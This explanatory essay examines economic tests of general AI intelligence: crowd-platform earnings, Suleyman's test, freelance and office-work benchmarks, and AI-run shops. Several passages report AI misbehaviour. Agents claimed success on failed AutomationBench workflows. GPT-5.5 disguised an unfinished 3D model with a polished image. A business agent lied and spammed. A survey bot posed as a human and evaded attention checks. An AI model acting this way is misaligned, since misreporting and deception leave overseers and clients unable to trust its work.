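Anyone who wants such a date has to assume that agreement about what machines can do at work would settle all disputes about their intelligence. Supporters of tests based on learning would reject that assumption.

### Nobody invented jobs to test machines

Newman observes that people have often believed a task requires intelligence, then decided it never did once a computer could do it. This happened with chess, Go and poker, and each time the standard for intelligence rose. People can also lower the standard. Aschenbrenner complained that many were "downward-defining AGI" as just a really good chatbot, when he meant a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.

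Tests made for AI also become uninformative as models improve. *RIP classic benchmarks*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours but AI cannot. Epoch AI considers this design obsolete and gives the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which models now score too well for the test to be informative. Mann said in 2025 that models reach the top of a new benchmark within six to twelve months.

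Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run small businesses, scores them by how much money they make. The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026) quotes one of its founders as saying "just go straight for dollars and like that's AGI". Earnings have no upper limit, so testers can still use them to rank models after percentage scores have reached 100. But no dollar amount marks human-level intelligence, so testers would have to choose a threshold.

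Jobs seem to offer a more stable test of AGI, because employers created them for their own purposes and neither sceptics nor AI companies can easily redesign the economy to get the verdict they want. This stability is useful in a definition. It is also useful in a forecasting marker, because people who bet on an event need its definition to stay the same until the event happens. But a stable test can still measure the wrong thing, so supporters would have to show separately that the jobs require general intelligence.

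Some supporters admit that they changed their standard for AGI to arrive at an economic definition. Newman says so openly, and answers that there is no authority to appeal to. Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. When it could not, he concluded that there was "more to intelligence and labor" than he had realised, and he now suggests a bar of automating 95% of knowledge work jobs. Gemini 3's failure does show that there is more to labour than he thought, but whether it shows the same about intelligence depends on why the model fell short.

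The argument also assumes that jobs stay much the same, while the argument from variety depends on them changing. If the tester fixes the list of jobs, developers know what to prepare for. Updating the list as the economy changes makes preparation harder, but the same system might then pass one year and fail the next.

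## What would it show if an AI earned money on a crowd platform?

Giving an AI an account on a crowd platform and seeing how much it earns seems to be a cheap way to run an economic test. What the result would show about general intelligence depends on how carefully clients check the work, which tasks they post, and whether a worker earns more by having more abilities or just by doing more work.

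### From posting to payment

The best-known crowd platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that had a human chess master hidden inside. According to IEEE Spectrum, the platform grew out of a system that Amazon used internally to distribute work that took little skill but was hard to automate. ACM Queue reports that its designers wanted it to handle many types of tasks. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) lists its uses as surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work.

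Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* describe how a task became a payment:

1. A client, or "requester", wrote instructions, set a price and a time limit, and posted the task.
2. A worker accepted the task, which started a timer. If time ran out, other workers could take it.
3. The worker submitted an answer, and the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Amazon took no part in the decision.
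4. If the requester approved, the worker received the money. If the requester rejected the answer for good cause, the worker got nothing.
5. Approvals and rejections affected the worker's reputation. Amazon gave its top workers a "Masters" qualification, based partly on their approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work, and some tasks were open only to them.

Amazon verified workers' identities and did not let them share accounts. Workers promised to use their "human intelligence and independent judgment" and not to substitute robots or scripts. Amazon also limited how many tasks a worker could do each day, partly to stop bots. An AI could earn money there only by using a person's account against the rules, so if everyone followed the rules, every AI would fail, however capable it was. A tester could ask a platform for an exemption, but clients might judge the work differently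 if they knew a machine was doing it.

Approval is also weaker evidence of good work than it sounds. If a client pays 3 cents for a label, and an employee on $15 an hour takes ten seconds to check it, the check costs more than the label. A sensible client will therefore check only a sample, or have several workers label the same image and accept the majority answer. If the client accepts the majority answer, a system gets paid for a wrong label whenever most of the workers make the same mistake.

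Nobody can run the test on Mechanical Turk any more. Amazon stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, and announced a month later that it would "permanently close" the service on September 30, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no specific reason, though AI had been taking over some of the simple data tasks the platform supplied.

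### No standard version of the test

No researcher seems to have published a standard test based on platform earnings, though people sometimes suggest that an AI would prove its general intelligence by making money online. A 2020 survey of proposed AGI tests, which the AGI Society cites, includes Nilsson's employment test, but that test counts jobs, not income.

Manifold's betting question *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* poses a similar test. The AI starts with an internet connection and at most $100, and receives an instruction as abstract as "go and earn money". The question excludes financial trading, gambling, theft and anything else where someone could run many agents and wait for one to get lucky. The AI may earn the money anywhere online, so crowd platforms are only one option.

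A simple platform test can use Nilsson's comparison with ordinary workers. An AI would pass if, without human help, it earned at least as much on a crowd platform as a typical full-time worker there. Clients choose the tasks, mark the answers and, by setting prices, decide how much each task counts, so the tester does not have to.

### The Turking Test

Researchers had already given a language model crowd workers' tasks in 2020, though not for money. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) tested whether a model could do a new task from written instructions, as people can. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, because they were still waiting for access to GPT-3.

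They chose three tasks that crowd workers had done to build well-known datasets:

- Given a photo's caption, write one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false.
- Given a paragraph from Wikipedia, write three questions that a phrase in the paragraph answers.
- Given the highlights of a news story, write three questions about the story.

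Efrat and Levy based their instructions on the ones the workers had received, but reworded them and kept the version that worked best. They also replaced visual cues, such as boxes to type in, with written prompts. Without these prompts, none of GPT-2's answers were valid. For each task they took 100 source texts that human workers had found easy and generated five outputs per text. Ten college graduates then judged the 500 outputs. The marking was lenient, so a valid answer counted even if rambling text followed it.

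Only two of 500 outputs were valid for the captions (0.4%), one for Wikipedia (0.2%) and 21 for the news stories (4.2%). The instructions for the news task banned "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained at least one banned question. GPT-2 also failed at much simpler instructions. When told to write a particular word of a sentence, such as the fourth, it succeeded about 2% of the time.

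Unlike a test of earnings, the Turking Test limits how much a system can be prepared for a particular task. Efrat and Levy point out that other researchers had already trained systems on thousands of examples to write comprehension questions. On a platform, such a system could have earned as much as a person who had only read the instructions. Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2 roughly the information a worker would get, so a pass would have been evidence that it could take on a task without special preparation.

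A later benchmark, *Tur[k]ingBench* (2024), comes closer to the conditions on a platform. The model works from a web page that contains the instructions, the material and the fields to fill in. The benchmark scores its answers against those crowd workers entered, so a model can lose marks for being more accurate than the workers.

### Language models as crowd workers

By 2023 language models could do much of this work. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers at classifying tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the writer's stance. The study counted a label as correct if it matched the one trained assistants had agreed on. ChatGPT had instructions but no examples, and it was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the Mechanical Turk workers. Each ChatGPT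 label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

Critics objected that clients don't usually rely on single workers. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore compared GPT-4 with a well-run crowd in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They had 415 workers label 3,177 segments of sentences from scholarly articles, and combined the workers' answers with eight algorithms. The best algorithm's labels were right 81.5% of the time and GPT-4's 83.6%, a much smaller gap than with single workers. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised the best result to 87.5%, so the workers got some segments right that GPT-4 got wrong.

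In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. Using the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% had used a language model. This is a problem for the platform test, because an AI that earns as much as a typical worker might only be matching people who paste in another AI's output.

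Bots can also get paid for worthless answers. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated responses. A researcher would probably have approved and paid for its answers, even though an invented person's opinions are useless for measuring what real people think.

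Few people seem to have concluded from these results that AI had become general. Gilardi and his co-authors drew conclusions about the cost and quality of labelling. At about the same time, Microsoft researchers argued that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, but they based this on its work in fields such as mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

An AI's text labels were not very impressive in themselves, because engineers had long been able to train a narrow program to label text if they had enough examples. One model's ability to do several labelling tasks from instructions alone was more impressive and is some evidence of generality, but a tester who looked only at income would have missed it. Discounting the labels could also be another case of people raising the standard once a machine has met it, since Amazon called its tasks "Human Intelligence Tasks" and described them as work that people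 did much better than computers.

### A million labels a day

Imagine a platform with 50 types of task and a system that can do only one of them, labelling images. In a day it does 1,000,000 tasks at 3 cents each. Clients accept 95% of its labels, so it earns

1,000,000 × 0.95 × $0.03 = $28,500.

A person on the same platform can do all 50 types of task. In eight hours, this person completes 400 tasks, eight of each type, and earns $60 at an average of 15 cents per task. The image labeller earns 475 times as much and easily passes the platform test, although it can do only one type. It passes because software can work faster than a person and run in many copies at once.

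A daily limit on the number of tasks, like Amazon's, would not solve the problem, because with a limit of 3,000 tasks the system would still earn $85.50.

The price of a task is also a poor guide to how much intelligence it takes, because it depends partly on how badly people need the money. Kauffman, who took up the work in 2015 after a serious illness and relied on it as a full-time job, describes most of it as underpaid and writes of having had "no meaningful choice". Many other workers were carers, single parents or people with disabilities who could not easily take ordinary jobs. The AI itself may also lower prices. If clients can buy labels directly from an AI company for 0.3 cents, they have no reason to pay ten times that on a platform. At the lower price the image labeller would earn $2,850 a day, 90% less, even though it labelled just as well.

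### Making range count

A tester could try to fix the test by changing its scoring. The table applies four scoring rules to the image labeller, the person, and a collection of 50 narrow programs, each prepared for one type of task.

| Score | Image labeller | 50 narrow programs | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily earnings | $28,500 | At least $28,500 | $60 |
| Daily earnings, counting at most $2 per type | $2 | $100 | $60 |
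| Types passed, out of 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| New types passed, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

If the test counts only the first $2 earned from each type of task, the image labeller's score drops to $2 and the person's stays at $60. To reach $60, a system has to earn money from at least 30 types. But the tester has to decide what a type is. If labelling cars, labelling boats and 28 other kinds of image labelling count as separate types, the image labeller can reach $60 too. The tester can't rely on clients' listings for this, because clients have no reason to sort tasks by the abilities they require.

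The tester could ignore income and count the types of task at which clients accept, say, 90% of the system's work. This removes the effects of both price and volume, but it requires enough tasks of each type to make passing by luck unlikely. A system whose work clients accept only 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting eight acceptances out of eight, so with eight tasks in each of 50 types, it would appear to have mastered about three types by luck. The 50 narrow programs would also still get a perfect score, just like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

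**Using newly posted types.** The tester could count only types that clients first post after the developers have stopped changing the system. In the example, none of the 50 programs can do any of the ten new types, while the person reads the instructions and does nine. This is the only repair that distinguishes the person from the collection of programs. It works for the same reason as the hidden tasks in Ng's test, and clients supply the new tasks, so nobody has to invent them. The tester has to check that a new type is more than an old one with a different layout, and record how many rejections the system needs before it gets the task right. A system with very broad training might also do well on types that are new to the platform but not to the system.

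With the third repair, the test becomes a reasonable measure of how well a system handles unfamiliar microtasks. By then the tester no longer counts money and uses the platform only as a source of tasks and of clients to judge the work.

### The work that suits a platform

Even a random sample of new tasks from a crowd platform would represent only the work that clients can post there. Each task has to be short and separable from the rest of the client's work, because a stranger has to be able to finish it alone before the timer runs out. Amazon described each task as "single, self-contained". The client also has to be able to check the answer well enough to accept or reject it without knowing how the worker arrived at it.

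Suppose a shop wants to remove duplicate entries from its product catalogue. A manager decides what counts as a duplicate (is the same shirt in another colour a different product?), writes instructions with examples, has software pick out 100,000 pairs that might be duplicates, and decides what to do when workers disagree. Each worker then sees two entries and answers yes or no. The manager has already dealt with the unclear parts of the problem, so a system could answer all 100,000 questions correctly and still be unable to do any of the manager's work.

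Microtasks reveal little about the ability to plan over weeks, remember what a client wanted last time, or notice that the client has asked for the wrong thing. They test a fair range of other abilities, including reading, listening, recognising objects and everyday common sense. A single machine with all of these abilities would have been remarkable in 2005.

The mix of tasks also changes as AI improves. Clients used Mechanical Turk for tasks that software could not do, and they can stop posting a task once software can do it cheaply. The remaining tasks are those that current AI does badly and those for which clients specifically want a human, such as answering surveys. A very capable AI might fail the test because other AI systems had already taken over so many tasks that little honest work was left.

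Some researchers have built benchmarks from the larger projects on freelance platforms such as Upwork. These projects leave more of the planning to the worker, but the client still usually decides what work should be done. Someone running a business has to decide that too.

### Suleyman's Modern Turing Test

In Mustafa Suleyman's test, an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The test avoids the main weakness of microtasks because nobody divides the problem up for the AI. Suleyman expected it to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. Fortune (2023) quoted his complaint that the original Turing test shows nothing about whether a system can plan over long periods, an ability he called "key to human intelligence".

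He wrote in 2023 that an AI might pass in as little as two years. Forecasters have been less confident. In November 2025, the 58 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) put the chance of a pass before 2030 at 17.8%, with a range of 8% to 61%. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* describes the test as "already being passed". To check such a claim, one would need to see the accounts and know who made the decisions and how many other attempts had failed.

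An AI could pass by lucky gambling, without any business sense. Suppose it puts all its money into fair bets, which on average neither gain nor lose, and stops when it reaches $1 million or has nothing left. On average it must end up with the $100,000 it started with, so it reaches $1 million one time in ten. Suleyman's AI has to sell things, but spending the whole $100,000 on one fashionable toy and hoping that it catches on is a similar gamble. If a developer makes 20 independent attempts at these odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The winnings would on average cover the stakes, and the developer could announce the successful attempt.

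A pass is much weaker evidence if the developer reports only the best of many attempts. Suppose that a capable AI would pass half the time and an AI that gambles would pass a tenth of the time. A pass in a single attempt, announced in advance, multiplies the odds that the AI is capable by 5. If the developer reports only the best of 20 attempts, a pass multiplies those odds by about 1.1. Repeated success would be much more convincing, since a gambler would pass three times in a row only one time in a thousand.

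The website Hackaday suggests an even simpler way to pass. A spreadsheet script that picked investment funds could reach $1 million if it had enough time. At a return of 7% a year, this would take about 34 years, so Suleyman's deadline rules it out. But a short deadline also makes risky bets more attractive.

The result also depends on starting capital. An AI that turned $1,000 into $10,000 would have made the same tenfold return as one that turned $100,000 into $1 million, and might have shown as much skill, but it would fall far short of $1 million. A person without $100,000 cannot attempt the test. The AI could also use the money to buy other people's abilities, by paying a designer for the product and an agency for the advertising. Publicity may be worth more than the money, because the first shop run by an AI from a famous company could attract curious customers, and a second shop run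 by the same AI might not.

The target is also ambiguous because it could mean sales or profit. An AI could buy $100,000 worth of goods and sell them for the same amount, and after doing this ten times it would have $1 million in sales and no profit. Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a betting question based on Suleyman's test, avoids this ambiguity by specifying net income, though it allows 12 months.

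Suleyman accepted that a person would have to give approval at various points, open a bank account and sign contracts. But if the AI proposes ten products and a person with retail experience vetoes the nine bad ones, the person has made the most important decision. Manifold's version lets the AI hire people as long as it makes the final decisions. The AI may also hire someone to decide whether a design is good enough and then approve that person's choice, so a program that approved everything a talented manager chose might pass. Choosing good staff is a skill that human founders rely on too. To find out whether the AI had contributed anything, a tester could run a second business with the same staff and a program that approved everything, and compare the profits.

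The original wording of Suleyman's test did not require the AI to behave honestly. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he specified that the AI must make the money "legally". Without this condition, the AI could take payment for goods and never send them, which requires no product, manufacturer or shipper. Fraud can take intelligence, but it lets an AI skip most of the work that was supposed to make the test demanding. Even the legal condition leaves room for spam and for misleading but lawful advertising. This is a practical concern, since Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that lied and spammed while trying to grow a small app business, though it still lost money.

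An honest, repeated and well-documented pass would be good evidence that an AI can plan and carry out a long commercial project. It would be stronger evidence of general intelligence than any income from labelling images, because the AI would have to combine many skills and respond to suppliers and customers. But the AI would have run only one kind of business, and a system built for online retail might be unable to do anything else. Suleyman calls a system that passes "artificial capable intelligence", not AGI.

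Failing would show very little. As Hackaday points out, most people could not turn $100,000 into $1 million either.

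## How much paid work can AI systems do now?

To measure how much paid work an AI can do, researchers collect work that people have already done for money, give the AI the same instructions and files, and have someone judge the result. In November 2026, the best system completed 41% of one set of freelance projects to a professional standard. On a set of office tasks, a model had already matched or beaten professionals 74% of the time in February. But when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, none did any task as well as Epoch AI expects of an employee. Much of the difference comes from how much of a job each test includes.

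### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses the larger projects that clients commission from freelancers, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. Its creators, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers on Upwork, for $41 each on average, and added some work from other sources. Each of the 240 projects consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. According to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and cost $200, while the means were 29 hours and $633.

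An agent receives the brief and the files, may not ask questions, and submits its work once. Three people then compare the result with the professional's. The agent passes if most of them decide that its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. They take about 11 minutes per project and agree with one another 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes.

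The best score rose from about 4% in February 2026 to 15.8% by July, when the creators tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of this increase came from giving agents more time and help. In the first round, agents typically had an hour per project, and the average submission cost $2.34 to produce. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July, agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Comparing 2.5% with 15.8% therefore exaggerates how much the models improved. The comparison is a fairer measure of what a buyer could get, since a buyer could use the same setup.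 The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, which is less than the median freelancer charged.

Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its grades matched human grades for older models. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a 3D model that was crude and unfinished. A judge had to open the 3D file and look at it to discover this, and AI systems are still poor at operating 3D software.

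An earlier benchmark, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, scores software work in dollars. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 real Upwork jobs that paid a total of $1 million, and reports that the leading models could not do most of them. In the coding jobs, a model "earns" the original fee if its software passes tests that engineers have checked. In the others, it has to choose the same proposal as the manager the client hired.

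Dollar scores give expensive jobs more weight, so one $10,000 job counts as much as a hundred $100 jobs. Manus passed 2.5% of the RLI projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of a possible $143,991), because it succeeded mostly at cheaper projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the same share of projects, but Sonnet's were worth about 50% more. SWE-Lancer covers only software work, so Ledger, the imaginary system that can do only software development and accounting, might earn the full $1 million.

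### Office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of occupations. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment. In another, the supervisor of a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Experts need about seven hours per task.

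The graders work in the same occupation. They rank unlabeled work from the model and a human expert, and each comparison takes over an hour. Graders may still be able to tell who did the work, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Two graders agree only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but the average over hundreds of them is more reliable.

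In October 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. The best score on the RLI that month was 4%.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the RLI projects that took people longer. Project length therefore probably doesn't explain the agents' weaker results on RLI, even though its projects take people about four times as long on average. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

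The kind of work explains more, because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the RLI mostly of work that a client looks at or listens to. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and similar categories because AI could already do many of the projects. Leaving them out makes the RLI more useful for tracking progress, but it means AI could do a larger share of real freelance work than the score suggests.

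A third benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), aims to cover every kind of professional work that people do on computers. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, in 55 fields drawn from the US government's classification of occupations. These projects became 1,490 tasks, of which 150 are public. Scripts do most of the grading. Typically, a script first checks a basic requirement, such as that a cutting tool will not collide with anything, and gives the task zero if the work fails. If the work meets the requirement, the script then measures its quality. A task counts as passed only if the work gets full marks.

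The best system in June 2026 was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It passed 24% of the public tasks. No system passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Scores that included partial marks were much higher than pass rates. On the easiest tasks, the same system scored 65% on average but got full marks on only 38% of them. Sun and colleagues examined one Claude agent's failures and traced about three-quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote an improvised script when a professional would have used specialised software.

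Automatic grading restricts which tasks the benchmark can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a script cannot measure how good the game is, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game because a script can compare the copy with the original. Game studios pay designers to decide what a game should be, and a system could reproduce an existing game without being able to do that.

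Benchmarks can also draw their tasks from fields where the most advanced AI is likely to be worth its price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by share of GDP and Agents' Last Exam for choosing them from a list of occupations. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and materials science, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in late November 2026. GDPx is a sensible way to compare new models for demanding work, but it cannot estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do, because it omits large parts of the economy.

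### From finished tasks to jobs

All of these benchmarks give the AI a complete assignment. An employee often has to work out what the assignment is, ask colleagues for missing information, and revise the work in response to their feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that models did worse when they received less context. Their benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The RLI excludes work with clients or in teams, such as tutoring and project management.

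Because of these omissions, Brand and Burnham think even near-perfect scores would not mean AI could replace whole professions. They expect people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to include more of the job by giving AI systems some of his own tasks. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one task, moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. The AI agent transferred some of the text to one site but made a mess of the footnotes. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.

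*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the systems failed all of Ho's tasks. It extends his experiment to other regular work at Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do, and the graders judged them by the standards they would apply to a colleague. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

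*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

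Epoch AI is one small research organisation, so its tasks are not a representative sample of the economy's work, and another employer might accept work that it would reject. A model can also fail every task and still have a high average score. If a report needs ten things to be right and a model always gets eight right, the model scores 80% but never produces a report that its employer could publish.

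The table sets the five measurements side by side.

| | Source of tasks | Who judges | What counts as a pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Past freelance projects | Three trained evaluators | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| SWE-Lancer | Upwork software jobs | Software tests, or the original manager's choice | Working software, or the same choice | Less than half the jobs (early 2025) |
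| GDPval | Tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations | Experts in the same occupation | Better than or equal to an expert's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects in 55 fields | Mostly scripts | Full marks | 24% (June 2026) |
| Epoch AI's test | Its staff's regular work | People, by hand | The standard expected of an employee | No task passed (November 2026) |

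### Reliability and checking

A benchmark usually measures whether a system can do each task once, but a job requires someone to keep doing acceptable work, so small error rates add up. An agent that has to produce 20 documents a month and gets each one right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of finishing a month without a mistake.

An employee who is stuck will often admit it, but AI agents have been less dependable about this. AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, has agents carry out business workflows across several applications, and a workflow counts as complete only if it passes every check. In one analysis cited by Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of the workflows it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Newer models complete more of the workflows, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% by November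 2026. But as long as agents report success on work they have failed, an employer has to check everything they do.

For the same reason, two very different AI systems could both score 41.3% on the RLI. One might succeed every time at certain kinds of project and never at the rest, so a company could give it only the kinds it does well and stop checking them closely. The other might have a 41.3% chance of success at any project, so someone would have to inspect everything and redo more than half of it.

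The second worker could still be worth using. Suppose that a task takes an expert seven hours, that checking an AI's attempt takes one hour, and that the expert starts from scratch if the attempt is no good. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the expert will spend an average of

1 + (1 − *p*) × 7 hours.

At Claude Opus 4.1's GDPval score of 47.6%, this is about 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. The company saves time whenever *p* is above 14%. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed several such arrangements and found that these could save both time and money. AI can therefore have a considerable economic effect while it still fails most tasks, and well before it can hold a job without supervision.

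### Businesses run by AI

Running a business requires sustained work and involves real payments. In the RLI and SWE-Lancer, by contrast, clients paid the original human workers, and the AI's "earnings" are only a score.

Andon Labs first had an AI agent run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Within a year the company had moved on to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while its employees greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, 2026, *We visited San Francisco's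 AI-run store so you don't have to*).

The early results were mixed. Luna made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. In *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026), a reporter found empty front windows, no sign outside, no price tags and many candles. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

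Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. In the company's account of the first weeks, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. Willison adds that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for the strangest purchases.

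Benchmarks that supply a complete brief would miss errors like these. Each order might have been well written and sent to a suitable supplier, but Mona had not considered the kitchen it was buying for. The staff caught the problem with the eggs, so the café's results reflect their common sense as well as the agent's ability.

Profit is a poor measure of an AI system's ability to run a shop unless it is compared with the profit of human managers. Rent, location and start-up costs affect a shop's profit whoever manages it. If an AI-run shop lost $50,000 in its first few months, and a competent human manager would have lost $45,000 in the same premises, the loss would show very little about the AI's ability. For a fair comparison, the operator would need to give human managers the same budget, lease and staff, and to run several AI-managed and several human-managed shops, because a single shop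 can fail through bad luck.

### How much of the economy the scores cover

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed experts on most GDPval tasks, winning 60% of the comparisons and tying another 14%. But those tasks come from only 44 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated wages, and they leave out the physical and interactive parts of those 44. Sun and colleagues divide digital work into 55 fields and count 16 that GDPval covers and 14 that the RLI covers. Their own benchmark covers all 55, but it excludes physical work, and a single task can be enough to count a field as covered.

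The RLI can't show whether AI can do most of the work even on Upwork, the platform that supplied most of its projects, because the benchmark's projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Suppose for simplicity that every category counts equally and that Claude Fable 5.2 would complete 41.3% of the projects in each of the 23. It could then do 15% of all the work on Upwork if it could do nothing in the other 41 categories, and 79% if it could do everything in them. The true figure is somewhere in between, because the missing categories include both content writing, which AI does well, and photography, which often requires someone to be there in person.

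Low benchmark scores are more informative than high ones about whether AI can replace workers. An AI that fails at self-contained projects with clear briefs will presumably also fail at jobs where it has to write the briefs and then do similar projects. The 2025 results of the Remote Labor Index (RLI) were therefore good evidence that AI could not yet replace most freelancers in design, video or architecture. A score of 100% would not show that AI could replace them, because freelancers also have to talk to clients.

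Mazeika and colleagues accept that limit, but they think a very high score would be evidence of generality. In their view, an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of people's general cognitive skills, and could take on new jobs as they appeared. They keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers cannot train a system on them. But developers could still train a system on thousands of other floor plans, advertisements and 3D models, and that system might get a very high score without being able to learn a new kind of job.

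## Can broad training pass the test without general intelligence?

A system could score highly on paid work because it can learn new kinds of work, or because its developers prepared it thoroughly for the kinds in the test. Economic tests usually record only the score. If preparation alone can produce that score, a system could do most paid work, and so pass the test, without general intelligence. This is the central objection to using economic definitions as tests, and its best-known source is a paper by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google.

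### Buying skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge of the task ("priors") or by supplying more training data ("experience"). Neither method necessarily makes the system better at anything else.

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table. The program stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and makes the same move. With unlimited data it could master any video game this way, although it only looks for near matches. Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more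 than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players found strategies that reliably beat it.

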